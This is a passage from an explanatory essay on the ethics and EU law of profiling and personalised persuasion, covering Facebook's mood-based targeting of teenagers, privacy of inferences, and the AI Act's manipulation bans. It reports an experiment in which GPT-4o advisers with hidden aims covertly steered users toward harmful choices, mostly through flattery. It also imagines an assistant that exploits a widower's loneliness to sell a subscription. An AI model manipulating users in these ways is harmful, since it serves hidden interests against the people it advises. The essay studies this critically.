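The accounts also disagree about whether it matters whose aim the influence serves. Susser and his co-authors mention the manipulator's ends in their definition, which makes the doctor's case harder to classify. Klenk thinks a school cafeteria manager can manipulate pupils for their own good by arranging the food so that they eat more healthily. Renzo agrees that acting for someone's good is no defence. If I manipulate you into reaching your own goal, I still impose my aim that you reach it, and I don't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

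Aims seem to matter more to how bad manipulation is than to whether it occurs. Sunstein (2023), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, thinks the ethical objections become very forceful as the manipulator's motives become more selfish and as attempts to bypass people's deliberation succeed. But a doctor with good motives can still go wrong. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article about doctors and patients, describes George Tsai's view that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic if it is motivated by concern and distrust, implies that the person can't reason well enough, and interferes with their thinking for themselves. A doctor who keeps bringing up the survival rate while the patient is trying to think might meet all three conditions.

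### An experiment that changed the adviser's aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave several versions of a chatbot the same kind of profile but different aims. They randomly assigned 233 people to six groups of about 40. Each person worked through three situations. Half the groups considered imaginary purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and the other half considered emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

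Each situation had four options, one that was best for the imaginary person and three that were harmful. A harmful option might be buying a cheap tracker whose subscription would eventually exceed the budget, or blaming yourself for everything in a conflict. People rated the options before and after talking to the chatbot for at least ten turns.

Every version of the chatbot was GPT-4o with information about the user's personality. A neutral version had instructions to help the user. A manipulative version had instructions to steer the user secretly toward one particular harmful option. It would score 100 points if it succeeded, 50 if the user chose a different harmful option, and nothing if the user chose the best one. A third version had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

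| Type of decision | Adviser | Shifts to a harmful option | Shifts toward the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Purchases | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Purchases | Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional problems | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional problems | Hidden aim and list of tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

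The percentages are shares of all decisions. A change from one harmful option to another also counts as a harmful shift, so the figures don't mean that 61% of purchase decisions began with the best option and ended with a bad one. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for harmful shifts on purchases with the neutral adviser, but only the 28.3% in its results section is consistent with the average it reports for all purchases.

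Most people in every group found their adviser helpful. On purchases, 13.2% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the chatbot had only a hidden aim, compared with 28.9% when it also had the list of tactics. The list seems to have made the chatbot's motive easier to notice without making the chatbot more effective. On emotional problems, fewer than 10% of people in any group mentioned such signs.

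The version with the list invented information in only 3.9% of its replies about purchases and 1.9% of those about emotional problems. Its most common tactic was to make people feel good, which it used in 29.8% and 45.8% of those replies, respectively. A rule against false statements would therefore have missed most of its attempts to influence people.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm, but the manipulative advisers also had instructions to think about the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities before each reply. The experiment can't separate the effect of these instructions from the effect of the hidden objective. It also can't show that the personality information helped, because every adviser had it. The problems were imaginary, so nobody stood to lose money or a friend, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

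The hidden aim was also unusually hostile, because the advisers scored points only if the user chose badly. A shop that earns a commission wants to sell you something, but that may be the thing that suits you best. The results are most relevant to companies whose interests conflict with their customers', for example because an unsuitable subscription earns more than a suitable product.

### Is manipulation wrong in itself?

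Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, defends a *Reductive View*, on which wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right of the person. Most philosophers think they can explain the wrong by a feature of manipulation, such as a mistake or a hidden influence, without mentioning any other wrong. According to Gibert's abstract, reproduced on the German website Soziopolis, the relevant rights are rights against other people's interference. We sometimes call these autonomy rights, but she denies that they are rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

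This would make some of the six cases much simpler. The pulse-reading chatbot arguably infringes your right to decide who monitors your body, whether or not its voice changes your opinions. A doctor who picks a figure just to get a signature may infringe the patient's right to give informed consent. The lipstick advertisements don't obviously infringe any right, which fits the common view that they are fairly harmless.

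The burglar picture is a harder case because it makes no false statement and the campaign may have obtained its data lawfully. Saying that voters have a right not to have anyone play on their anxiety would only restate the original complaint about manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point that Gibert needs rights we already have some independent reason to believe in. If there is no such right here, she would have to accept that the campaign did not wrong the voters by manipulating them.

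*Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, objects that her examples of acceptable manipulation come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people disagree about whether manipulative tactics are acceptable. It suggests asking instead whether manipulation is wrong by default. A bluff in poker could then be an exception, because the players have agreed to a game that includes bluffing. A voter who sees a campaign's advertisement has made no such agreement, so the campaign would still need an excuse.

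### Wrongs that true arguments can do

The philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas have challenged the idea that a company does nothing wrong if it uses a profile only to choose good arguments. Persuasion can wrong someone even when it meets their definition of rational persuasion, which McKenna (2025) discusses in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*. By that definition, you rationally persuade people if you change their attitude only by giving them reasons, they change it because they recognise those reasons, and you intend all of this.

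Someone can mislead you with true statements. Suppose the loading bay closes at nine in the morning and your deliveries arrive at noon. The chatbot has both facts but mentions only the bay. McKenna describes a historian who presents a hero in a plain, factual style while leaving out whatever is unflattering. McKenna says the historian may be engaged in rational persuasion but is clearly being manipulative. Noggle could agree, because you now wrongly believe that the plan solves your problem. So the accurate answer about the loading bay is innocent only if the chatbot hasn't left out something you would obviously want to know.

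Choosing who sees a message can also mislead people. It misled Alice and Bob, who each saw only one of a politician's two promises about immigration. Thomas Mitchell argues that this can happen even if the communicator uses only rational persuasion. A chatbot that answers each person's stated objection does some of this selection automatically. If nobody asks about the cost of the bus lane, it never comes up, even if every conversation is well reasoned.

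A persuader may also have no business giving you reasons at all. Suppose an app infers from your messages that your marriage is in trouble and shows you a law firm's thoughtful case for divorce. Even if every point is sound and relevant to you, you could resent it, because a stranger has intruded on a decision you had not discussed with anyone and perhaps had not yet thought through. A close friend might have been entitled to make the same points. None of the five accounts of manipulation explains this complaint very well, since it would remain even if the firm were open about its methods and sincerely wanted you to understand your reasons.

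These problems can arise offline, but finding the right audience and reaching it quickly is easier online. Marin (2024) blames the online environment in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, a reply to Mitchell and Douglas. If Marin is right, it could be wrong to make an argument in a social media feed that would be fine to make in person.

But an appeal that states no argument can still help people respond to reasons. McKenna's example is a video of factory farming with very little narration. Viewers who change their minds may be responding to what happens to the animals, which is just as rational as following an argument. A picture of a burglary could also draw attention to a real danger, so a campaign isn't manipulating people just because it uses a picture or arouses an emotion.

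### Does disclosure cure the problem?

Disclosing the use of a profile solves the problem only if secrecy was the whole problem. Disclosure comes closest to solving it when the problem is hidden influence, because an influence that people understand is no longer hidden. But the notice has to explain the influence. "This advertisement is personalised" doesn't tell anxious voters that the campaign chose them for their anxiety. Even a clear warning may not protect people. Carrella and colleagues found that pop-up warnings didn't remove the advantage of tailored political advertisements.

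Admitting to playing on a person's weakness usually doesn't remove the weakness. Suppose a betting app tells a compulsive gambler, "We are sending you this free bet because you find it hard to stop." The company has hidden nothing, and the gambler may well believe the message and place the bet anyway. The company is still playing on a weakness, in Rudinow's terms, and the gambler may still be acting against his own better judgement, in Noggle's. The admission might even make things worse, because it shows that the company knew about the weakness.

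Disclosure can't repair false or missing information either. If the chatbot invents a statistic, telling you that it adapted the figure to your situation leaves you with the same false belief, and may make the figure sound more relevant. You need the chatbot to correct the statistic, or to give you the loading bay's closing time if it left that out.

Before you talk to the pulse-reading chatbot, you have to be told about the readings and given a way to refuse. If you find out afterwards, you can be angry, but you can't take back the readings or know what you would have thought without the soothing voice. You may also struggle to judge what you have agreed to, like the participant in Wei and colleagues' study who knew about the sensing but couldn't tell what the chatbot did with it.

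Disclosing the adviser's aim may be more useful than disclosing the profile. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a view, defended by Radim Bělohrad, on which manipulators always present intentions that differ from their real ones. The advisers in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues fit this description, because they behaved like ordinary assistants while trying to lead people to bad choices. A disclosure such as "This assistant earns more if you take out a subscription" would have given people a reason to check its advice on that point. The experiment did not test whether this would have helped.

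The doctor can tell the patient that out of every hundred people who have the operation, ninety survive and ten die, and then give her time to ask questions. This is better than explaining her own choice of words. The patient may still give one number more weight than the other, but she has both, and she can ask what the doctor would do in her place.

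## Is building the profile wrong even if it is never used?

Facebook researched when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. In 2017 it denied that anyone had used this research to target advertisements. If that is true, no advertiser manipulated a teenager with it, but many people would still think Facebook had done something wrong.

According to Ponsford's *Duopoly*, the research came to light when *The Australian* obtained a 23-page presentation that Facebook had prepared for a bank. By monitoring posts, pictures and other activity in real time, Facebook could reportedly work out when young people felt stressed, anxious, useless or like failures. The data covered more than six million young people, according to Cabulea's *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (2017). Facebook confirmed that the document was real, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document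 that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017). The document included the phrase "moments when young people need a confidence boost".

Facebook first responded that the research seemed to have skipped the company's review process for sensitive data, according to IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals*. It then published a firmer denial. *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* said that Facebook offered no tools for targeting people by their emotional state, that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that the data was anonymous and aggregated.

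Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy at Facebook until 2017, contradicted this under oath in April 2025. She told a Senate hearing that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and that it shared this information with advertisers (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). If a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, for example, she said that was a good time to sell the girl a beauty product. In written answers, she added that such targeting was widespread throughout her years at the company (Wynn-Williams, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*).

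She had worked closely with Facebook's leaders, but the company had also fired her, and Meta says that her memoir mixes old claims with false accusations. Her written answers cite a 2016 guide for advertisers on how to "tap into emotions" and a patent application for inferring users' personality traits, including emotional stability. These documents show that Facebook was interested in the subject, but not that any advertiser reached a particular girl because she felt worthless.

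Suppose, then, that the denial is true. Facebook's software still had to sort individual teenagers' posts before anyone could add up the results. If Facebook threw away each result after counting it, it had only statistics and no profile of anyone. Now imagine that it kept a score for each user. Ella, who is 14, has a score that predicts when she will feel worthless. No employee ever looks at it, and no advertiser ever uses it. Has Facebook wronged her?

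### Can a belief wrong someone?

Marušić and White think that beliefs can wrong people in the same way actions can, by falling short of the regard people may legitimately expect from each other. If your partner has betrayed your trust and now tells you it won't happen again, you could believe your partner or refuse to. You could also calculate, from your partner's character and circumstances, a 60% chance that it's true. Marušić and White say that you would then be treating what your partner said as evidence, as you might treat a dark cloud as evidence of rain, rather than believing or distrusting your partner.

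One objection to this view is that it seems odd to call a belief immoral if the evidence supports it. If the evidence doesn't support it, the believer has already made a mistake in reasoning, and a moral criticism adds nothing. Marušić and White answer that evidence isn't the only respectable basis for a belief. We are also entitled to take a person's word unless we have special grounds for doubt. When we could either rely on the evidence or take the person's word, we may owe it to them to take their word. If Ella writes to a friend that she's fine, the friend can believe her or ask again, whereas the software uses how often the word "fine" goes with low mood.

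Basu argues in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* that even a true belief that never comes to light can wrong someone. In one of her examples, a racist hermit finds a photograph of a man called Sanjeev and concludes that he smells of curry. Sanjeev has in fact just cooked a curry, and he will never hear of the hermit, but Basu thinks the hermit still wrongs him. She also discusses Sherlock Holmes, who is much more like a profiler. Holmes reasons carefully from calluses and stains and is usually right, but people resent him. Basu thinks this is because he looks at everyone as something to study, predict and manage.

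Neither example quite fits Ella's score. The hermit keeps his belief to himself, but the belief is racist, and that may be what wrongs Sanjeev. Holmes needn't despise anyone, but he announces his conclusions. In the film scene that Basu quotes, Watson is curious about the method until Holmes says he can tell from Watson's shape that he is fond of custard tarts. It is harder to say what is wrong with a belief that is accurate, well supported, free of contempt and never revealed.

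In *Against Strawsonian Epistemology*, Kornblith argues that good relationships require beliefs based on evidence. When his wife says she will be late for dinner, he trusts her without reviewing her record, but he thinks his trust rests on decades of evidence that she is honest. He denies that this treats her as an object. He also imagines a friend, Jerry, who is reliable except about his own children, whose faults he can't see. Kornblith would quietly discount Jerry's praise of them, and he thinks this wouldn't harm the friendship.

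Evidence matters even when someone makes a promise. In another of Kornblith's examples, Mary has tried and failed several times to quit smoking, and now promises Ibrahim that she will. If she refuses to discuss her record and insists that he take her word, he has good reason to worry. She would reassure him more by explaining why this attempt might go differently, which requires her to look at herself from the outside.

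Marušić and White reply briefly that Kornblith doesn't adequately explain what it is to believe a person. But they don't claim that the objective attitude is always objectionable, and Basu grants that predicting people well can be a way of being thoughtful toward them. So nobody in this debate has to say that Kornblith wrongs Jerry by knowing about his blind spot. Unlike in Ella's case, Kornblith learned what he knows by living alongside the people in his examples, and they can answer him. His wife could complain if he doubted her word, and Jerry could produce a school report.

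A defender of Facebook might say that none of this applies, because nobody believes anything about Ella. Her score is a number in a database that no employee has read. Perhaps a company or a sufficiently advanced model can have beliefs, but both ideas are controversial, so Ella's complaint should not depend on them.

Facebook could have wronged Ella by building the score, even if no belief about her resulted. People resist the idea of wrongful beliefs partly because we can't choose what to believe, but a company does choose whether to build a model of teenagers' moods. Basu makes a related point about individuals, who can't believe things at will but can choose what evidence to look for.

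### Inferring what someone hasn't told you

Ella told nobody that she felt worthless. If someone at Facebook had learned this by reading her diary, they would have invaded her privacy. Some philosophers think a prediction can also invade privacy. They compare prediction to looking into a locked safe with an X-ray machine. If a statistical method revealed the contents about as reliably, they argue, the owner might have just as much reason to object. Legal scholars, including Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019), have asked whether the law should protect inferences as well as the data behind them.

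The philosopher Lauritz Munch has proposed that privacy rights protect us against certain forms of inquiry. He wanted to explain how the US National Security Agency could violate people's privacy by collecting their data, even though it doesn't examine most of what it collects and so learns nothing about most of them. If the inquiry itself is the wrong, it can occur without anyone learning anything. This would cover a score that no one reads, as well as an inaccurate score, which reveals no secret.

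Ella can't prevent such inferences by being discreet, just as she can't prevent predictions from Likes that way. In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz discuss how information that some people share can reveal things about others. If thousands of girls delete a selfie and then write that they feel ugly, software can infer from Ella's deleted selfie that she feels ugly too, even if she writes nothing.

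*Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (2024) defends the opposite view, which it calls the *Inference Principle*. It holds that if you obtained some information legitimately, you can infer whatever you like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose a friend sees you turn down wine and soft cheese at a party and realises that you are pregnant. You have less privacy than before, but she only watched you eat, and she could hardly help having the thought. A right that forbade the inference would give you control over what she thinks.

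In Ella's case, much depends on the word "legitimately". She sent private messages so that Facebook would deliver them to her friends, and she deleted the selfie because she didn't want anyone to have it. According to Wynn-Williams, Facebook analysed private conversations and deleted posts to work out people's emotional states. Even if Facebook was entitled to handle this material, it may not have been entitled to study it for clues about Ella's mood.

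Suppose an acquaintance wants to know whether you are pregnant and spends a month noting what you eat and drink in public. The acquaintance reaches the same conclusion as your friend at the party, and both rely on things anyone could see, so the Inference Principle also treats them alike. Most people would feel wronged only by the acquaintance. Munch's view can explain this, since only the acquaintance conducted an inquiry. Someone who accepts the principle would have to say that the acquaintance did nothing wrong, or that the wrong was not a violation of privacy.

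### Power that nobody uses

Suppose your neighbour copies your front-door key without asking and never uses it. You would still want the copy back, because your safety at home now depends partly on his self-restraint. Some political philosophers have long argued that a slave with a kind master is unfree for much the same reason, since the master could stop being kind whenever he likes.

Vold and Whittlestone (2019), in *Privacy, Autonomy, and Personalised targeting*, argue that technology companies gain power over users by knowing a great deal about them while users know very little about the companies. They find this power more worrying than that of democratic governments, which answer to voters. Their main concern is how companies use data, but a company that could exploit a profile has some power over the person even when it doesn't.

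In its response to the leak, Facebook described its review process as stricter than the law required, then admitted that the researcher apparently hadn't followed it. If the denial is true, Ella is safe because Facebook has decided not to sell access to her when she feels low. Facebook could reverse that decision next year, or a thief could copy the database.

The argument is weaker if the profile wouldn't work. A shop that knows you like best-sellers may have a slightly better chance of selling you boots, which gives it little power over you. A company that knows when a compulsive gambler has just been paid could do him serious harm. It is unclear which of these cases Ella's score is closer to. Wynn-Williams told the Senate that people buy more when they feel bad about themselves and that advertisers understand this, but she cited no test of the claim on teenagers.

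We also give some people this kind of power all the time. Your doctor may know what you are allergic to, what frightens you and how much you drink, and you would be worse off if she forgot. You accept this because she has to keep your secrets, you can ask to see your notes, and she could lose her licence. On this view, the problem with Ella's profile is that Facebook holds it without comparable checks, so the remedy might be to add them instead of banning the profile.

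### Predicting people without asking them

Holmen (2023), in *Is it getting too personal?*, rejects the idea that predicting what people will choose requires their consent. He quotes Herschel and Miori, who object that targeting based on large amounts of data presumes a person's will without explicit consent. In reply, Holmen imagines that he always buys lace-up shoes from the same shop, and that today's pair comes without laces. An assistant who remembers his earlier purchases brings a selection of laces to the till. The assistant has predicted what he will want without asking, and surely hasn't done anything wrong. Holmen can't think of a good reason to judge a computer's prediction differently.

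A much more serious version of the objection comes from criminal law. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen discusses the philosopher Antony Duff's view that respect for people's autonomy forbids us to label them dangerous until their own criminal conduct has shown that they are, no matter how many people like them have committed crimes.

Jorgensen doesn't think we need to go this far. She argues that it is disrespectful to harm someone because of a prediction that they will offend, even if merely making the prediction isn't. Statistics about other people can't justify the harm on their own, because one new fact about the individual could overturn the conclusion. If the same reasoning applies to advertising, the serious wrong begins when a company uses a prediction against someone, and nobody has used the prediction about Ella.

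Holmen's example shows that requiring consent for every prediction would be absurd. Drivers predict what pedestrians will do, and nobody expects them to get consent first. But the shop assistant predicted a preference and then made an offer the customer could decline, whereas Ella's score predicts when she will be least able to judge an offer sensibly. You could be happy for people to guess what you want and still expect a say before anyone studies when your judgement is at its worst. It would be reasonable to ask a 14-year-old's parents too.

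Prediction can also do people a great deal of good, but they may object to it even when the aim is to help them. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned Twitter for posts suggesting that the writer might be suicidal and alerted people who followed the writer. The posts were public, and the aim was to save lives. After protests, the charity suspended the app within nine days and never brought it back. Nobody had asked the writers whether they wanted their posts scanned and flagged, and an alert could also reach a follower who wished them harm.

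### How people react to inferences about themselves

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their own chat histories. Each person picked one inference that stood out from each of six categories, such as relationships and goals. The software then added the remaining inference it ranked most sensitive in each category. Each person rated twelve inferences, except one who had only eleven, for a total of 215 ratings.

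People were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was about 4 out of 5, and one person compared the result to a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising:

| How people rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest on both intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
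| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

When an inference surprised people, they objected less to its content than to how the system could have reached it. A woman who read that she might be socially isolated said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected the system to draw it from her earlier conversations.

People rated 166 of the inferences as accurate but thought 23 of these were not useful for the system to know. One participant who mostly used ChatGPT for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family. People's comfort also depended on who would receive the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 if the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside services used it to act on the person's behalf.

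The 18 participants knew a lot about AI, and being comfortable with something doesn't make it right. Unlike Ella, they could also read each inference, trace it to the messages behind it and decide whether to tell the researchers about it. Some of their curiosity was probably a response to being shown the inferences. Still, the results make it hard to argue that every inference about a person is an insult, and fit the narrower complaint that people mind when a system goes further than they expected or passes the result to someone they never chose to deal with.

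### Noticing a weakness and searching for one

The hardest objection to all four arguments is that we often have to know about a weakness to avoid exploiting it. If a friend has given up drinking, you need to know that before you suggest meeting in a bar. People who refused to learn about each other's weaknesses would keep triggering them by accident.

Companies can sometimes avoid the problem with a general rule. Facebook could refuse to show advertisements for diet pills to anyone under 18, and it wouldn't need to know which girls feel ugly. But a betting company that wants to leave compulsive gamblers alone while advertising to other adults has to know who the compulsive gamblers are.

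Knowing someone's weak points isn't always wrong, so the objection to profiling probably lies in how the knowledge was acquired. You *notice* a susceptibility if you learn of it while dealing with the person for some other reason, as Kornblith would with Jerry. You *search for it as a means* if you look for it because it would help you get something from the person. One way to tell the difference is to ask how the searcher would feel about finding nothing. If Ella turned out to be happy and confident, a worried friend would be relieved, but a marketer hoping to reach girls who need a confidence boost would be disappointed.

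It can be acceptable to search deliberately for someone's vulnerabilities. A doctor who asks questions to find out whether you are depressed is doing this, but she does it to treat you, and you know what she is doing and can refuse to answer. Noticing a vulnerability by accident can also stop being innocent, depending on what happens next. A salesman may happen to notice that a customer is grieving. If he makes a note of it because grieving people don't haggle, he has begun to treat her grief as a means, even if he never sees her again.

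The coat shop's software searches for your susceptibilities as a means of selling you coats, but what it finds is usually harmless, so any wrong is small. Testing whether you buy more coats after a bad day would be much worse.

Even if Facebook's denial is true, the company looked for young people's low moments, by its own account to help marketers, and gave the results to an advertiser. It was looking for a weakness as a means to selling, whether or not an advertisement followed. However, if the data was anonymous and aggregated, the study singled nobody out. The teenagers could complain that Facebook had studied them as a group to help marketers understand them as customers, but each of them would have a weaker complaint than Ella, because her score is about her individually.

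### A drawer, a blocklist and a lonely user

Suppose Facebook discovers an unused score it made for Ella and locks it away. Whether the company has wronged her depends first on why it made the score. If the purpose was to sell her things when she felt worthless, leaving the score unused doesn't undo the wrong of making it. A man who reads your diary in the hope of blackmailing you has wronged you even if he loses his nerve. Keeping the score gives Ella a further complaint, because somebody could still use it. Deleting it would remove that danger but wouldn't undo any wrong done in making it.

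If the score was a by-product of software meant to detect bullying, Ella has much less reason to object to how it was created. She would still have good reason to want it deleted once it had served its purpose.

Suppose a betting company examines its customers' records, concludes that one man can't stop gambling, and blocks all its advertising to him. It searched for his weakness deliberately and without his permission. If it had asked, he might have denied the problem, so a strict consent rule would fail some of the people who most need protection. The company did this to protect him and loses money by doing so, so it is hard to see how it wrongs him.

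But the same list would be valuable to someone who wanted to target the customers most likely to lose everything, and a small change to the software could put it to that use. The company can reduce this danger by recording only that it must not advertise to the man, and not that free bets on a Friday evening bring him back. If it ran tests to find that out, it was looking for a way to tempt him, whatever it now does with the results. Because the company may be wrong about him, he should be able to find out about the block and challenge it.

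The last case is an AI assistant that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A woman asks it for a birthday dinner recipe for one. In its reasoning, the assistant notes that she may be lonely, decides that this is irrelevant to her question, and gives her the recipe. Understanding what people write involves drawing conclusions about them, and an assistant that couldn't do this would be much less useful. This assistant did so while trying to help with dinner. If it had gone on to consider that lonely people renew their subscriptions, and how to keep her talking, it would have been treating her loneliness as a means. But if she had sounded desperate, it would have been wrong to set the thought aside.

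Williams and colleagues' warning about written reasoning applies here too, so the assistant's notes alone can't show that it set the thought aside. A better test would be to send the same request many times, with and without signs of loneliness, and compare the answers. If the assistant urges the lonely-sounding users to keep chatting and lets the others go, the signs of loneliness are affecting what it does, even if it describes them as irrelevant in its reasoning. A warmer tone might be harmless, so someone would have to check how the answers differed.

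It also matters whether the assistant keeps the guess after the conversation ends. If it saves "probably lonely" to its memory, it has created a small profile that another program may later read for a different purpose. The guess could also easily be wrong. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted to tell ChatGPT that it had mistaken a single request for a habit. The woman with the recipe may have a husband who works nights and a party planned for the weekend, but she can't correct the note unless she knows it exists.

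## Do laws and company rules forbid the profile or its use?

If the woman who asked for the recipe lives in the European Union (EU), she can demand to see the note that she is "probably lonely" and ask the company to correct it. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives her these rights even if nobody has used the note. Most of the EU's other rules apply only once someone uses a profile to pick an advertisement or influence a decision.

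### Rules on the profile itself

The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour. This definition covers both trait profiles and persuasion profiles. The law bans neither, but a company must tell people about the profiling and have a legal ground for it, such as their consent or a "legitimate interest" that their own interests don't outweigh.

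Advertising can be a legitimate interest, within limits. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta needed consent to personalise advertising using what people did on other companies' websites and apps. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices* explain that the extent of the processing counted against Meta.

The GDPR is stricter about data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects, which companies mostly can't use without explicit consent. The EU Court of Justice has held that these rules also cover data that reveals such facts indirectly, so a list of harmless-looking Likes may be covered if a company uses it to predict who is gay. The list of subjects doesn't include personality or a tendency to buy products described as best-sellers.

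You can also object to direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop profiling you for that purpose. This comes close to a right to make the coat shop stop using its record of you, but you first have to know that the record exists.

The EU is now revising the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that data should not count as personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person. This might have mattered for the coat shop, which knows you only by a cookie. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states' governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

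### Rules on targeting

The Digital Services Act (DSA) bars online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from targeting advertisements with profiling that uses sensitive data. It also bars them from using any profiling to advertise to someone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor. In the EU, Facebook therefore couldn't use Ella's score, or even a profile of her taste in football, to advertise to her. But the DSA's advertising rules don't stop it from making the score.

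A shop that sells only its own coats isn't a platform, so these rules don't bind it. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would extend both advertising bans to traders in general, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 13 would forbid harmful personalised pricing aimed at people the trader knows to be minors or vulnerable. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after the law entered into force.

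In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not include that ban. Under the proposal, traders also need not collect more data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable, so shops are not forced to profile all their customers to protect them. But a shop can also stay within the rules by not finding out which customers are minors or vulnerable, much like the political party that preferred not to know how its advertiser found voters.

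The EU has the strictest rules on political targeting. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), a campaign can use personal data to target online political ads only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* adds that the consent must be separate, so a campaign can't include it in a general agreement. The regulation also forbids profiling based on sensitive data, including political opinions, and forbids targeting anyone at least a year below voting age.

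These conditions apply when a campaign uses the data, but they also cover how the data was collected. A European campaign today couldn't lawfully use Kogan's data to target the friends of his app's users, regardless of how accurate their personality scores were.

The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, which also describes the labels that political advertisements must carry. Google and Meta stopped running political advertising in the EU around then rather than comply, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. Wikipedia's article on the regulation lists other observers' complaints, including that the definition of political advertising is too broad and that guidance came too late.

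The companies' withdrawal removed generic political advertisements along with targeted ones. A small party that wanted to show everybody in a city the same message lost two of the main places to advertise it. Politicians can still post on Facebook for free, and Facebook's software still determines who sees the posts.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation itself. Two prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An amendment in July 2026 added two more prohibited practices but did not roll back anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Commission says in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that its guidelines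 on the original prohibitions are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that meets three conditions together.

1. *Technique.* The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. One of the Commission's examples is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data.
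2. *Distortion.* The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
3. *Harm.* The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" is misleading, because no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission says that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn approval from the people who rate its answers. Williams and colleagues produced the second kind of learning with simulated users. But the ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company took suitable precautions against harm.

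Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. The Commission accepts that this test may not work for personalised manipulation, since a message written for one person may not affect the average person. In such cases, authorities can consider the effect on the individual.

Article 5(1)(b) concerns AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It has the same requirements of distortion and significant harm, but doesn't require proof of an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's examples include advertising ruinous loans to people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money. Debt or temporary unemployment may qualify as a specific situation, but the model of someone's phone does not, even if it is a clue to their income.

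Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden, and the Commission doesn't fully take either side. It describes manipulation as covert "in most cases", but it also includes influence that people notice and can't resist. Unlike all five philosophical accounts, the law requires significant harm. The Commission accepts that a manipulative system can fall outside Article 5 because it does too little harm.

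### Selling to a lonely man

Suppose an AI assistant concludes from a widower's late-night messages that he is lonely. As his free trial runs out, it tells him it would miss their talks, and he subscribes for €20 a month. The company has instructed the assistant to make this kind of appeal to lonely users.

Article 5(1)(b) doesn't protect him, because the Commission says that loneliness can happen to anyone and so isn't a specific social or economic situation. It might have protected him if the assistant had targeted him because old age had weakened his judgement or because he was deep in debt.

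The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may fall under Article 5(1)(a). The assistant probably meets the technique condition, since it exploits a weakness it has secretly inferred and claims a feeling it very likely doesn't have. The guidelines give a similar example of manipulation, in which a system secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

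The distortion condition depends on whether he would have subscribed anyway. He may enjoy the conversations and think €20 a fair price. The authorities wouldn't have to prove that the line about missing him changed his mind, but they would need good grounds to think it was likely to impair his judgement appreciably.

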